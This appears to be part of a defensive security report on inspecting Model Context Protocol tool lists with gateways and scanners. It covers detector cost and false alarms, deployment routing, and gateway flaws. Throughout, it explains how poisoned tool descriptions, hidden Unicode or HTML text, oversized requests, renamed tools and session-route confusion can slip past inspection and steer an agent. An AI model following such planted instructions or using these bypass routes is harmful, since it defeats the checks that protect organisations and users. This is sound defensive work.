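A Deny rule blocks a request only when its expression is true. If the expression fails to evaluate, the gateway treats it as false and lets the request pass unless another rule blocks it. A Require rule blocks a request whenever its expression isn't true, including when it fails to evaluate.

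Upgrading to version 1.4.0 was therefore not enough for a company with a rule like Guan's. The long request, which had passed because the rule checked only its harmless beginning, still passed after the upgrade because the rule failed. To block it, the company had to replace the Deny rule, for example with a Require rule that the phrase be absent.

In version 1.6, agentgateway returns HTTP status code 413 (Content Too Large) and rejects any MCP request whose body exceeds the limit, so the outcome no longer depends on the kind of rule.

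Guan also describes a flaw that could make the gateway apply the wrong rules to a request it had read in full. A client could start a session with one server and continue it through a route meant for another. The gateway then applied the second server's rules but sent the calls to the first. The project rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.4.0. The July revision has no protocol sessions, but a gateway that still serves older clients needs the fix. A gateway that checks definitions needs a similar safeguard, because it has to compare each list with the pins of the server that sent it.

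### Could the same thing happen with a tool list?

Guan tested requests, and a request for a tool list is very short. The tool definitions arrive in the server's response. According to agentgateway's *Variables and functions*, neither its HTTP nor its MCP authorisation rules can read that response. An operator therefore can't use these rules to block a poisoned tool list based on its text, with or without the flaw Guan tested.

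Other parts of agentgateway can read responses, including an outside program that an operator connects to process them. Expressions that read responses have the same size limit as those that read requests. According to agentgateway, if a response exceeds the limit, the variable for the complete body is unavailable and only the beginning remains. A check that relied on the beginning would repeat the earlier mistake with tool lists, leaving the rest of the list unchecked.

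Streaming makes inspection harder. Agentgateway's *Body buffering* explains that, by default, the gateway forwards a body piece by piece as it arrives, and the gateway's documentation warns that expressions about streamed responses can give inconsistent results. An operator can have the gateway collect the complete response before forwarding it, and should do so for tool lists.

The 200-tool limit in MuleSoft's policy is a similar gap, and it does affect tool lists.

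A gateway could instead block every list it can't read in full. This would rarely affect legitimate servers. The invented company's 60 definitions come to about 57,000 tokens, or roughly 230 kilobytes at four characters per token. A two-megabyte buffer, agentgateway's default for model requests before version 1.6, is about nine times that size. A list from a single server that exceeds such a limit is unusual enough for someone to look at it.

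### What clients change after the inspection

Claude Code shows how much a client can do to a tool list after it has passed a gateway. These are the main changes that Anthropic documented in September 2026:

| What Claude Code does | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Loads definitions on demand | At first, only the tools' names and the servers' instructions |
| Adds the server's name to the tool's name | A longer name than the one in the server's list |
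| Rewrites some input schemas | A simpler schema and an extra sentence in the description |
| Leaves out tools with invalid schemas | No definition, but a note that explains why the tool is missing |
| Leaves out tools that the organisation has blocked | No definition |
| Reuses a list from an earlier session, if this feature is on | The stored definitions |

When Claude Code leaves out a tool or loads it later, the gateway has read more than the model. This can cause false alarms about text that never reaches the model, but the gateway has still inspected everything the model reads. Rewriting a tool definition is more of a problem because the model then reads text that the gateway never inspected.

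Anthropic's API doesn't accept schemas that offer alternatives at the top level, such as a customer number or an email address. Claude Code therefore merges the alternatives into one list of arguments and adds a sentence to the start of the description explaining which arguments belong together. The added sentence comes from Anthropic, so it is unlikely to be malicious, but a hash of the final text won't match the pinned hash.

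The model may also receive less of a tool description than the gateway did. Two unofficial guides, claude-howto and Claude Code Internals, report that Claude Code cuts off tool descriptions at about two kilobytes. According to a reply in the forum thread *Notion MCP Tools Descriptions Incomplete/Truncated in Cursor, Causing Function Malfunctions*, Cursor also shortens them. These are weak sources, and either product may have changed since.

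Shortening a poisoned description usually makes it less dangerous, because the model can't follow an instruction that was cut off. But shortening can also remove a warning. A model judge in the gateway might accept a tool for deleting files because the last line of its description tells the agent to ask the user first. If the client cuts off that line, the model gets the tool without the warning. If the client's length limit is known, the inspector should check the shortened text as well as the full text.

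Other clients also load definitions on demand, including GitHub's Copilot agent, whose documentation describes a search much like Anthropic's. Whether Claude Code uses this search depends on the settings, the model and the service that runs the model. According to Anthropic, the search is off in sessions configured for US health-data rules, and the user can't turn it on. One employee's model may therefore read all of a server's definitions at the start, while a colleague's reads only a few.

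Clients and gateways also rename tools when they combine lists. Two servers may each have a tool called "search", so the specification recommends adding a server identifier to the tool names. It also warns that the name a server gives itself may not be unique.

ToolUniverse's *MCP Tool Name Shortening* explains that calls fail if the prefix and tool name together exceed 64 characters, so the ToolUniverse server shortens its own tool names to leave room for the prefix. A tool can therefore have three different names, one in its documentation, one in the server's list and one in the model's context.

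A security rule written for the wrong tool name may never apply. Claude Code lets users set up hooks, which are programs that run at certain moments, such as before a tool call. If a plugin supplied the server, the full tool name includes the plugin's name. Anthropic points out that a hook written for the server's plain name therefore never runs for that server's tools. If the hook was a security check, the calls go ahead without it. A company can find such a mistake by making a test call that the rule should block.

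Gateways can also replace text. Since version 1.6, an operator who combines several servers behind agentgateway can replace the "instructions" text sent to the client with the company's own wording. This is a useful defence because the providers' instructions then can't reach the model, but a scanner that contacts the servers directly will still report on the original text.

Claude Code can also start a session with a tool list it saved in an earlier one. The client doesn't connect to the server until the model calls one of the server's tools, so the gateway receives no request until then. The saved list is safe if it went through the gateway when Claude Code first fetched it. A company that has just installed a gateway should clear saved lists, because some may date from before the inspections began. Anthropic turned this feature off by default in version 2.1.238, except for accounts in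 a gradual rollout.

These behaviours change quickly. Between versions 2.1.195 and 2.1.238, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles schemas with alternatives, invalid schemas, failed refreshes and saved lists. Anthropic also controls some of this handling through settings that the program downloads, so two computers running the same version may treat the same definition differently. A company that wants to know what its model reads has to test the clients it runs.

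### Characters that don't show on a screen

Unicode, the standard computers use to store text as numbered characters, includes some characters that are invisible and others that look exactly like ordinary letters. A reviewer may therefore approve a sentence that looks harmless while the model receives additional text. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* covers one range of invisible characters and recommends asking for approval again after a change.

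Formatting can also hide text from an inspector. If an approval screen renders a tool description as HTML, it hides any HTML comments, but the model still receives them.

The specification recommends that tool names contain only unaccented English letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. It gives no such advice for descriptions, which contain most of the text. Anthropic's API enforces a similar rule for the names of a tool's top-level arguments, and Claude Code normally leaves out tools that break it.

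Banning unusual characters from descriptions would block legitimate text. A Japanese description needs Japanese characters, and some scripts and emoji need invisible ones to display correctly. It makes more sense to show reviewers a visible code in place of every invisible character, and to have a person check any definition that contains an invisible character for no obvious reason.

A gateway that removes invisible characters should hash each tool definition as it arrived, before removing them. Otherwise, a definition with hidden text and one without can produce the same hash, and the pin won't reveal the change. If the gateway then scans the cleaned version, it should also send that version to the client, so that the model reads the same text as the detector.

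### Choosing where to inspect

No single position gives an inspector everything. Much depends on whether it reads the user's own list and whether it can see the client's changes:

| Where the check runs | Reads the user's own list | Sees the client's changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner with its own account | Not always | No | May miss tools for other roles |
| Scanner with the user's permissions | Usually | No | The server may recognise the scanner |
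| Gateway | Yes | No | Some traffic never reaches it |
| Client, when the list arrives | Yes | No | Each client needs its own check |
| Client's final request to the model | Yes | Yes | The text may no longer match the pins |

The simplest addition is to hash the definitions the client received and compare the result with a hash of what the scanner or gateway recorded. If the hashes differ, the two programs read different text. The comparison needs no detector and could run on a server's first day of use. Vercel's optional check already works on definitions that an application has received, though it covers only some of their fields. A company that builds its own agents can add the comparison itself, but for a closed product such as Cursor, the vendor would have to add it.

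Inspecting the final request to the model is more thorough, because all the servers' definitions appear there as the model will read them. The inspector can judge combinations, such as one tool's description that gives instructions about another. But it has to trace each renamed or rewritten definition back to an approved one, and a client update can suddenly change many of them. A company could reasonably run a detector on the final request and leave the pins in the gateway.

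A check inside the client also runs on the user's computer. A malicious local server often runs there with the same rights as the user, so it may be able to alter the check or its stored hashes. The company should keep the approved hashes somewhere the user's account can't change them.

For most companies, the best place to start is a gateway that reads whole responses and blocks any it can't read in full. In Claude Code, this is less disruptive than it might seem, because the client keeps its existing definitions if a refresh fails during a session. Before version 2.1.214, a temporary error replaced them with an empty list. At the start of a session, there may be no earlier list. In that case, the agent has to work without that server until the review is finished.

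## How much delay, cost and false alarm does inspection add?

A gateway that checks a tool list before passing it on makes the agent wait, usually not for long. If the gateway stores its earlier verdicts, an ordinary list fetch at the invented company should take roughly ten milliseconds longer than without a gateway. Checking a list full of new definitions takes longer, as does checking tool outputs, where a model judge can add seconds. False alarms will probably be a bigger problem for the company than the delay.

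### A formula for one list fetch

The gateway adds delay in three ways. Messages have to pass through an extra program (the hop), the gateway has to collect and parse the server's reply, and it has to run a detector on any definition it hasn't already checked. For a list of n definitions, of which k are new or changed:

```
delay = hop + reading + n × h + (k ÷ p, rounded up) × d
```

In the formula, h is the time to hash one definition and look it up, d is the time the detector takes to scan one definition, and p is the number of definitions it can scan at once. The formula treats all scans as equally long, but in practice each batch takes as long as its slowest scan.

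### The hop and the reading

The closest measurement of a tool-list gateway's delay comes from *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), which tests a proxy that omits tools an agent's role doesn't permit. Across 1,000 list requests on a single machine, the median processing time was 1.5 ms, and 99 percent of requests took 4.4 ms or less. The proxy answers from its own database and doesn't scan the tools' text, so these figures exclude the time needed to contact the server and run a detector.

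*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) tested a gateway under heavier load. The gateway, which carries requests to language models and runs on the open-source proxy Envoy, added a median of 4 ms, and 10 to 11 ms at the 99th percentile (the time within which 99 percent of requests finish). The results were almost the same at 1,100 and 2,300 requests a second, on two or four instances with four virtual processors each. The measurement stopped when the response began, so it leaves out the time a gateway would need to read a tool list.

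None of these tests timed reading the definitions separately. The company's 60 definitions come to about 230 kilobytes, which a modern processor should parse in a few milliseconds. Waiting for the end of the list adds little delay, because the client needs the whole list anyway.

For local servers, *Cartograph* (2026) found that a gateway added about 5 ms to a call, though ten trials are too few to measure so small a difference reliably. Starting the server took about 400 ms, and the handshake and tool list took another 250 ms. A gateway that kept the server running would avoid most of this startup time, so calls could be faster than without a gateway.

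The distance to a server may add more delay than the software does. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) measured a median of 0.39 ms for HTTP messages within one machine. For a remote server in the same region, it estimated 30 ms without a proxy and 62 ms with one. Both estimates come from a model of network delay, so they are only a rough guide.

The delay also depends on the gateway's settings. In *The Reality and Performance of MCP Traffic Routing with Envoy AI Gateway*, Barrera and Hughberg timed calls to a simple tool on an M1 laptop and published the script. By default, their project's gateway added tens of milliseconds per new session, almost all of it from encrypting the session identifier. Using far fewer rounds of computation in the encryption cut the delay to 1 or 2 ms but made the encryption weaker. Clients that use the July 2026 revision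 have no protocol sessions and should avoid this delay.

Vendors' comparisons are harder to use. agentgateway (2026) reported a 99th percentile delay of 1.97 ms for its own product and 32 ms for its rival LiteLLM, at full load over 32 connections. When agentgateway repeated the test at a target of 3,000 requests a second, its own figure fell to 0.44 ms. These tests used a mock model server, without MCP traffic or inspection, so they measure only how fast the software can forward a message. LiteLLM claims that its new Rust gateway adds 0.7 ms and gives 258 ms for its older Python one. Google claims that header routing greatly reduces delay at the gateway but gives no figure.

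### Running the detector

The detector usually adds much more delay than the extra network hop. Xing and colleagues timed MCP-Guard on a server with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card and two 64-core processors. Per sample, the rules took 1.8 ms and the classifier took 55 ms, while GPT-4o-mini took 788 ms as the sole judge. The full system with GPT-4o-mini averaged 506 ms. Three existing tools took between 0.6 and 6.2 seconds in the same test.

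The full system was faster than the judge alone because the earlier stages settled some samples. That saving may largely disappear in normal use. The detection results suggest that the early stages could block a sample but passed any they considered harmless to the judge. If attacks were much rarer than in the test, almost all of a company's new definitions would go through all three stages, at about 845 ms per definition.

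A staged detector can be much faster if its early stages, which take little compute, can clear a text as well as flag it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes one for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safety rules. Its first two stages settled about 98 percent of the samples, and the average time was 33 ms. But if an early stage wrongly clears a poisoned text, that text never reaches the better detector.

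A judge also takes longer when it writes more. The judge in MCP-Guard answers with one word. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026), the judges wrote a structured assessment and criticised it before giving a verdict, which took 1.4 to 5.9 seconds per prompt. Two small classifiers took 0.04 seconds on a laptop chip but caught only 16 and 40 percent of the attacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the judge that Singapore's government technology agency uses for its public chatbots, caught 87 percent in 1.5 seconds. The test used chatbot prompts, so the detection rates may not hold for tool definitions.

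Switching on the models' internal reasoning slowed inspection but did not improve the combined score for precision and detection in any model that Le and colleagues tested.

Some scans also take much longer than average. A classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took 53 ms on average, but the slowest 1 percent of requests took more than 326 ms. If a gateway ran 60 such scans at once, at least one would have a 45 percent chance of being that slow, assuming the scans didn't affect each other.

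### Sixty new definitions, and sixty old ones

The table covers a case where the company's five tool lists arrive as one list of 60 definitions. A classifier scans the definitions one at a time, and a judge scans them ten at a time. The table leaves out the hop and the reading.

| Detector | Time per definition | All 60 are new | One has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes only (assumed) | 0.05 ms | 3 ms | 3 ms |
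| Classifier (assumed) | 20 ms | 1.2 s | 23 ms |
| Classifier, measured by Xing and colleagues | 55 ms | 3.3 s | 58 ms |
| Model judge (assumed) | 1.5 s | 9 s | 1.5 s |
| GPT-4o-mini, measured by Xing and colleagues | 0.79 s | 4.7 s | 0.79 s |
| GPT-5.1, measured by Le and colleagues | 4.0 s | 24 s | 4.0 s |

Every row falls to 3 ms if nothing has changed and the gateway has stored its verdicts. Each stored verdict contains the detector's conclusion about a text, the text's hash and the detector's version. When the same text arrives again, for any user, the gateway reuses the verdict. When the detector changes, the gateway can rescan the 60 definitions in the background.

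Checking a tool definition on its own doesn't show whether it is safe in combination with other tools. A description that mentions another server's tool may become harmful only when the company adds that server, so the gateway should check such descriptions again when the set of tools changes.

Without stored verdicts, the detector would scan 12,000 definitions a day, or about 11.4 million tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, having a judge read them would cost about $11 a day, compared with about 6 cents in total to read each definition once. Both figures leave out the judge's instructions and answers. Both amounts are small, and the larger benefit of storing verdicts is that 200 agent sessions a day no longer start with a wait of several seconds.

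### Why tool outputs cost more

Like pins, stored verdicts are of little use for tool outputs. A verdict can be reused if an agent reads an unchanged file again, but a web page that shows the current time has a different hash at every visit and must be inspected each time.

If an agent session makes ten tool calls, one after another, a classifier that takes 55 ms per call would add about half a second in total, which few users would notice, while a judge that takes 1.5 seconds per call would add 15 seconds. Long outputs can take longer because many small classifiers accept only a few hundred words at a time, so the gateway has to split the text. A company could therefore run a classifier on every output and use the judge only for tools that read text from outsiders, such as web pages and incoming email.

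### Checks that take fifteen minutes

Some checks before installation take even longer than AI-Infra-Guard's ten minutes per server. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for flaws in a server's code. The program first traces whether a tool's arguments can reach a dangerous operation, such as a shell command. It then uses language models to write and revise prompts until an agent triggers the flaw in a running copy of the server.

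The check took an average of 926 seconds per server on 500 randomly chosen servers, including 83 seconds for code analysis and 813 for attempts to trigger a flaw. At that rate, the company could check its five servers in about 77 minutes.

In that time, the program produces stronger evidence than a scanner's alert. Across 39,884 code repositories, it found 106 previously unknown flaws and demonstrated a working attack for each. On 130 servers without flaws of this kind, it raised no false alarms, while Cisco's scanner flagged 32 servers, or 24.6 percent. Sun and colleagues attribute this to Cisco's model judge, which reads descriptions and treated some legitimately powerful tools as unsafe. The comparison favours their program because they chose the harmless servers for lacking the flaws it looks for, and the program doesn't look for poisoned descriptions.

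### How false alarms add up

A detector with a low false alarm rate can still raise a false alarm on many tool lists. If it wrongly flags a harmless tool definition with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm among n harmless definitions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a 1 percent rate and 60 definitions, that is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent.

The next table applies the formula to the false alarm rates calculated earlier from the MCP-Guard test, which used an estimated 621 harmless descriptions.

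| Detector | False alarm rate | Expected false alarms in 60 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scan | 0.2% | 0.1 | 9% |
| MCP-Guard, rules only | 0.6% | 0.4 | 32% |
| Assumed example | 1% | 0.6 | 45% |
| MCP-Guard, classifier only | 2.3% | 1.4 | 75% |
| MCP-Guard, all stages with GPT-4o-mini | 6.4% | 3.9 | 98% |

The figure for MCP-Scan is based on a single false alarm. The scanner's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9 percent, which would raise the 9 percent to about 42 percent. Rates also differ between tests. If Cisco's scanner flagged harmless servers as often as it did in the VIPER-MCP test, a company with five harmless servers would have a 76 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

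The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, which isn't quite true. One developer often writes all of a server's descriptions in the same style, so a detector that wrongly flags one may flag several. For the same false alarm rate, this clustering means that more lists will have no false alarms, but lists that do have them will tend to have more.

Most alarms will be false if poisoned definitions are rare. Suppose one definition in 1,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches it. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector also flags about ten harmless definitions, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct. These numbers are assumed, but reviewers in MCPZoo also confirmed only a minority of the sampled alerts, 40 percent.

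### The same alarm every day, or a different one

If a rule wrongly flags the company's email tool, it will do so in all 200 agent sessions every day until someone records an exception. A classifier with fixed settings will generally do the same. This is easy to fix, but the exception should apply to the hash of the approved text, so that it lapses if the provider changes the description.

A model judge is less consistent, partly because of its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words. Xing and colleagues set it to 0.7. Le and colleagues found that identical inputs could get different verdicts even at a temperature of zero.

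Without stored verdicts or exceptions, a company that checks 12,000 definitions a day with a false alarm rate of 1 percent will get an average of 120 false alarms a day, whichever detector it uses. Fixed rules have a 55 percent chance of causing no false alarms at all, and if there are any, the same one or two tools usually trigger them. If a judge's verdicts varied completely at random, about 45 percent of sessions would have at least one false alarm, often for a different tool each time. A user might find the calendar tool missing in the morning and back after lunch. Real judges are probably in between, with stable verdicts on clear cases and changing ones on borderline text.

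Storing the first verdict stops the variation but can preserve a mistake. If a judge catches a certain poisoned definition nine times out of ten, the gateway has a one in ten chance of storing it as safe. Le and colleagues suggest judging each text several times and combining the results. For a new definition, the gateway could ask the judge three times in parallel and send any disagreement to a person. This would triple the cost of the scan, but only for the first fetch.

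### Blocking or reporting

A gateway that only reports findings can forward the tool list immediately and run the detector afterwards, so the agent never waits for the detector. A false alarm then takes up a reviewer's time. At ten minutes per alarm, the 0.6 false alarms expected from the company's first scan would take about six minutes to check, but 120 repeated alarms a day would take 20 hours. A reporting gateway should therefore group alarms about the same text.

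When a gateway blocks flagged tools, each false alarm interrupts work. The disruption depends on how much the gateway blocks and whether anyone already uses the tool. Removing one flagged tool may stop a few tasks, while rejecting the whole list would remove an average of 12 tools. Holding back a new tool for a day is usually harmless. If an approved tool's description changes, the gateway can often keep sending the approved version while a person reviews the new one, as long as the old arguments still work.

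A company can measure its own false alarms before it starts blocking. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, administrators first run new controls in "shadow mode", which evaluates real requests and shows the results without blocking anything. Those controls limit spending and access to models, but the same method would work for a detector. With only 60 definitions, a reviewer could check every alarm and record the exceptions before blocking starts.

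## How do organisations deploy the two, and which traffic avoids the gateway?

A company can scan each server before admitting it, then send all traffic through a gateway that checks every later tool list. But the gateway can inspect only the messages that clients send through it. Local servers, servers that employees add themselves and connectors in hosted services such as Claude and ChatGPT bypass it unless the company changes how they connect.

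Most of the public information about these deployments is vendor documentation, which describes what a company can set up but not how many companies have done so or how well it worked.

### Four placements

| Placement | Who runs it | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy on each machine | IT department | Messages between servers and the clients that use the proxy, including local servers | Hosted connectors and clients that don't use the proxy |
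| Central HTTP gateway | Platform team | Tool lists, calls and outputs from every client that connects through it | Local stdio servers and direct connections |
| Managed client | IT or security administrators | The address or start command of each server | The text of the definitions, and every other client |
| Background scan | Security team | Configuration files and, if the scanner connects, the current definitions | Hosted connectors, some clients and changes between scans |

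Of the four, only a proxy on the machine can read live messages between a client and a local server. But the IT department has to install and update it on every computer, and an employee with administrator rights can remove it.

A central gateway is easier to maintain. It can also cover a local server that doesn't need files on the employee's laptop, because the company can run that server on a shared machine behind the gateway.

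A managed client loads only the servers that an administrator has approved. It checks a server's address or start command but doesn't read what the server sends, so it can't stop a rug pull by an approved provider. Its main use alongside a gateway is to make clients connect only to the gateway.

Background scans can find servers that the other controls missed, but they only report them and don't block them. They also need the location of each application's configuration. In April 2026, Snyk's Agent Scan couldn't automatically find MCP servers in OpenAI's Codex or in OpenCode, so an employee who used only those two could have had a dozen servers without the scan reporting any.

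### Local servers and servers that employees add

According to Anthropic, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect it to any MCP server by default. An administrator can restrict this by placing a managed-mcp.json file on each machine. Claude Code then loads the servers in that file and rejects any added by the user, a plugin or a command-line option. If the file lists only the gateway's addresses, Claude Code has no direct route to the remote servers behind it.

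The managed-mcp.json file doesn't affect connectors that the Claude desktop app can pass to its own coding sessions. An administrator has to restrict those connectors in the organisation's Claude settings.

The company also needs device-management software, or something similar, to put the file on employees' machines. Anthropic can deliver other settings centrally when a user signs in, but not this file. For a contractor's laptop that the company doesn't manage, the best available control is probably a centrally delivered list of allowed servers.

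An allowlist is easy to set up wrongly. Claude Code merges users' own allowlists with the company's, so employees can allow more servers unless the administrator turns on a setting that ignores users' lists. An entry that matches a server by name offers no protection, because the user chooses the name and can call any server "github".

For a local server, an entry can specify the exact start command, including the package version. But Claude Code doesn't compare the environment variables in the configuration, some of which change what code a program loads when it starts. Anthropic suggests that administrators who also want to set those values define the server in managed-mcp.json. Claude Desktop also supports extensions, which are packaged local servers. Organisations can turn them off or limit which ones people can install.

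Other clients have similar controls. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes lists of allowed and denied servers for GitHub Copilot. The Copilot app, Copilot's command-line program and Visual Studio Code currently enforce these lists, but other editors may not. Cline, a coding agent, can block local servers entirely and stop users from adding remote ones, although its documentation recommends an allowlist for most organisations.

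Updating these lists by hand would be tedious. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes a company catalogue that generates the Claude Code allowlist from the servers an administrator has approved. This links the scan before admission to what employees can run.

None of these settings affects a client the company doesn't manage, such as a script a developer writes with the Python SDK. Restricting who holds the credentials works better for these clients. If only the gateway holds the password for the customer database's server, a script that connects directly can't log in. This doesn't work for services where employees have their own accounts, or for local servers that need no login.

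### Hosted connectors

Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* states that Claude connects to a custom connector's server from Anthropic's cloud, whether the employee uses the website, the desktop app or a mobile app. Neither a proxy on the employee's laptop nor a firewall around the office can therefore inspect the tool list or the calls. Local servers that a user configures in Claude Desktop still run on the user's machine.

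The company can't make Anthropic's cloud use the office network, but it can choose which address the cloud contacts. On the Team plan, only an owner can add a custom connector, while on Enterprise, anyone whose role permits it can add one too. Whoever adds the connector can enter the gateway's address instead of the provider's. The gateway then fetches the tool list from the provider and inspects it before returning it to Anthropic.

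For this to work, the gateway has to accept connections from Anthropic's published IP addresses. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* explains that Anthropic doesn't forward users' IP addresses or IDs to servers, and that only an OAuth login can identify an individual. Without that login, the gateway can still compare definitions with their pins, but it can't apply different rules to different employees.

Some companies won't want their gateway on the public internet. Anthropic offers them a tunnel, a research preview that Enterprise customers can request. The customer runs two programs inside its network. One opens an outgoing connection that carries Claude's requests in, and the other forwards each request to an internal address the customer has set. That address could presumably be the gateway's. The tunnel only carries traffic, so without a gateway behind it, nobody inspects the tool definitions.

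Runlayer, which sells a gateway, points out that Claude Code logs in to servers itself and doesn't use the tunnel. A company that uses both Claude on the web and Claude Code therefore has to set up two routes to the same gateway.

OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a similar arrangement for ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API. A program in the company's network fetches waiting requests from OpenAI and passes them to a configured server, which could again be the gateway. An administrator has to control both the permission to create or use tunnels and the separate permission to add custom servers in ChatGPT, because ChatGPT can reach a public server without a tunnel.

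ChatGPT's compliance logs include the usual records of app use but not the tunnel's own traffic. An administrator can compare these records with the gateway's log. If they show someone using an app whose traffic should go through the gateway, but the gateway's log has no matching request, the app is probably connecting directly.

Personal accounts are outside these controls. On Anthropic's individual plans, users add connectors themselves, so an employee who does company work in a personal account can connect it to anything. The company can forbid the practice or block the service on its own network, but it can't inspect the connectors' tool lists.

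### Coverage by layer in MCP-DPT

The April 2026 survey *MCP-DPT* compares 13 defences with a list of 49 attacks. It sorts the attacks into six layers by which part of the system should stop them first. The averages below come from the survey's figures for each product.

| Layer | Best product's coverage | Average of the 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | 26% |
| Server and tool execution | 50% | 24% |
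| Model | 44% | 16% |
| AI application | 38% | 14% |
| Client software | 36% | 12% |
| Network transport | 50% | 8% |

By these figures, coverage is lowest in the network, the client and the application, which together determine whether traffic goes through a gateway. The survey classifies only MCP-Guard, the research gateway, as both scanning before execution and monitoring at run time, so a company that wants both will probably need two products.

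The researchers arrived at the percentages by judgement, without testing any product. They count an attack as covered if a defence is positioned to detect, block or limit it. On this basis, they credit Cisco's scanner with covering tool poisoning, although its rules did no better than chance in the test by King and colleagues.

The survey also contradicts itself. It describes the registry layer as one of the best protected in one place and as under-defended in another. It credits ToolHive, a product for deploying servers, with covering all the registry attacks, but its attack-by-attack table shows no product that covers them all. The text states that only one product covers any transport attacks, while the survey's figures show three. The broad pattern may still be right, but a company shouldn't choose a product based on these percentages.

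For rug pulls, the survey places the first defence in the registry and a second in the application, in case the harmful behaviour starts after approval. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* also argues for enforcement beyond the gateway.

### A combined procedure

Suppose that three of the invented company's five servers are remote and two are local, and that its employees use Claude Code, Copilot and Claude on the web. The company could divide the work like this:

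| Step | Who decides | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Security team | Usage logs name a server that isn't in the catalogue |
| Admission scan | Security reviewer | The record contains an error or nothing where the verdict should be |
| Pinning | The same reviewer | The first list at the gateway doesn't match the pins |
| Forced routing | IT department for clients, the Claude organisation's owner for connectors | An unapproved test server loads on an employee's machine |
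| Inspection of each fetch | Security team sets the rules, platform team runs the gateway | A planted change on a test server raises no alert |
| Review of changes | Security reviewer, after asking the server's owner | Changes wait for days, or the reviewer approves a planted bad one |
| Removal | Security engineer on duty | Logs show calls to the server after its removal |

To build an inventory, the security team combines the background scans with the connector list in the organisation's Claude settings. If an administrator turns on detailed logging, Claude Code can also export the names of the servers and tools people use. These logs would reveal a server that the scanner isn't built to find, but an unmanaged client sends no logs.

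**Admission scan.** The department that wants a server names an employee to answer questions about it (the "owner" in the table). The reviewer then scans the server in isolation and reads its code if available. Cline advises checking the server's permissions and whether anyone still maintains it. If the scan fails, the organisation doesn't admit the server until someone finds out why.

The reviewer approves the definitions and pins them by storing their hashes where employees can't reach them. One of the two local servers can move to a shared machine behind the gateway. The other has to read files on employees' laptops, so its tool list will never pass through the gateway. The company fixes that server's package version and defines its start command in the managed configuration.

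**Forced routing.** The IT department gives Claude Code and Copilot the gateway's addresses and the one approved local command. The owner of the company's Claude organisation adds only gateway addresses as connectors. Anthropic suggests that an administrator test a managed machine by listing the servers that Claude Code loads and by trying to add one that isn't approved. If an employee's own servers still appear in the list, Claude Code isn't reading the managed file.

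A gateway can't trust the headers of requests that use older protocol versions. Körbächer makes the gateway team responsible for handling these requests and has the platform team set a date for shutting down the old endpoints.

To check that the gateway inspects tool definitions each time a client fetches them, the platform team can run a harmless server of its own and change one tool description every week. The team should see an alert the first time a client fetches the changed list. Without this test, the team can't easily tell whether a week without alerts means that the gateway found no changes or that it didn't inspect the definitions.

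**Review of changes.** The department's contact explains why a definition changed, but the security reviewer decides whether to approve the change, because the department mainly wants its tool back. During the review, the gateway keeps sending the approved definition where it can.

**Removal.** The engineer first blocks the server at the gateway, which cuts off everyone who reaches it that way. The Claude owner then deletes the connector for the whole organisation, and the IT department adds the server to the clients' deny lists. Someone also has to revoke the server's credentials and clear stored tool lists. If the company provides a remote server through Claude Code's central settings, an open interactive session disconnects from the server once it reads the new settings, but an automated run stays connected until the run finishes.

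### Failing open or closed

The company has to decide in advance what happens when one of these controls breaks, because some fail open without anyone choosing it. GitHub's lists fail closed, so Copilot blocks servers if the policy is malformed or Copilot can't verify it. Claude Code's managed file has no effect if it's in the wrong place, and employees can then add servers as before. A background scan fails open too, because a laptop that stops reporting can still run any server. The security team should look for missing reports as well as alarms.

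The gateway should block any server's tool list that it can't inspect, because a malicious server may be able to make inspection fail on purpose, for example by sending an oversized list.

An outage of the whole gateway is harder to handle, because blocking everything stops legitimate work. With 200 agent sessions spread evenly over the day, about eight would start during a one-hour outage, and sessions already in progress would also lose their tools. But failing open, which means letting traffic bypass the gateway, would require a direct route and credentials from every client to every server, and employees could use that route on any other day. A company that has forced its traffic through the gateway no longer has this fallback and is better off running a second copy of the gateway.

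The tunnels work the same way. If the program in the company's network stops, OpenAI's requests fail until it reconnects.

The company has more discretion over tool outputs. During an outage, it could let output from its own stock database through unscanned for an hour, while blocking web pages and incoming email. The head of security should approve this exception in advance, and it should expire automatically. The gateway should count every message it passes without inspection and alert someone at the first.

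### The gateway as a target

A gateway often holds credentials for every server behind it, so an attacker who controls it may reach all of them. Even a flaw that doesn't give full control can let a user bypass the gateway's rules.

One example is the session flaw that Guan found in agentgateway (GHSA-mvgg-jvj2-4frq), which has a CVSS severity score of 8.1 out of 10. In the test, a client opened a session on a route to a sensitive server, although that route's rule denied all traffic. The client could then continue the session on a second route that allowed all traffic and call the sensitive server's tools. Each rule was correct, so a reviewer reading only the configuration would not have found the flaw.

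The flaw affected gateways that had several servers on different routes and clients that used protocol sessions. The fixed version records which server each session belongs to and blocks its use with any other server.

An earlier flaw, CVE-2026-29791, was in the agentgateway feature that presents an ordinary web service as MCP tools, which builds a web request from the arguments of each tool call. Before version 0.12.0, agentgateway didn't sanitise the arguments, so a caller could add parameters or headers to the request. For example, if a tool looks up an order by its number and the model supplies "42?include=card_details", the web service might receive a parameter that the tool was never supposed to send. A poisoned description or web page could lead the model to write such an argument.

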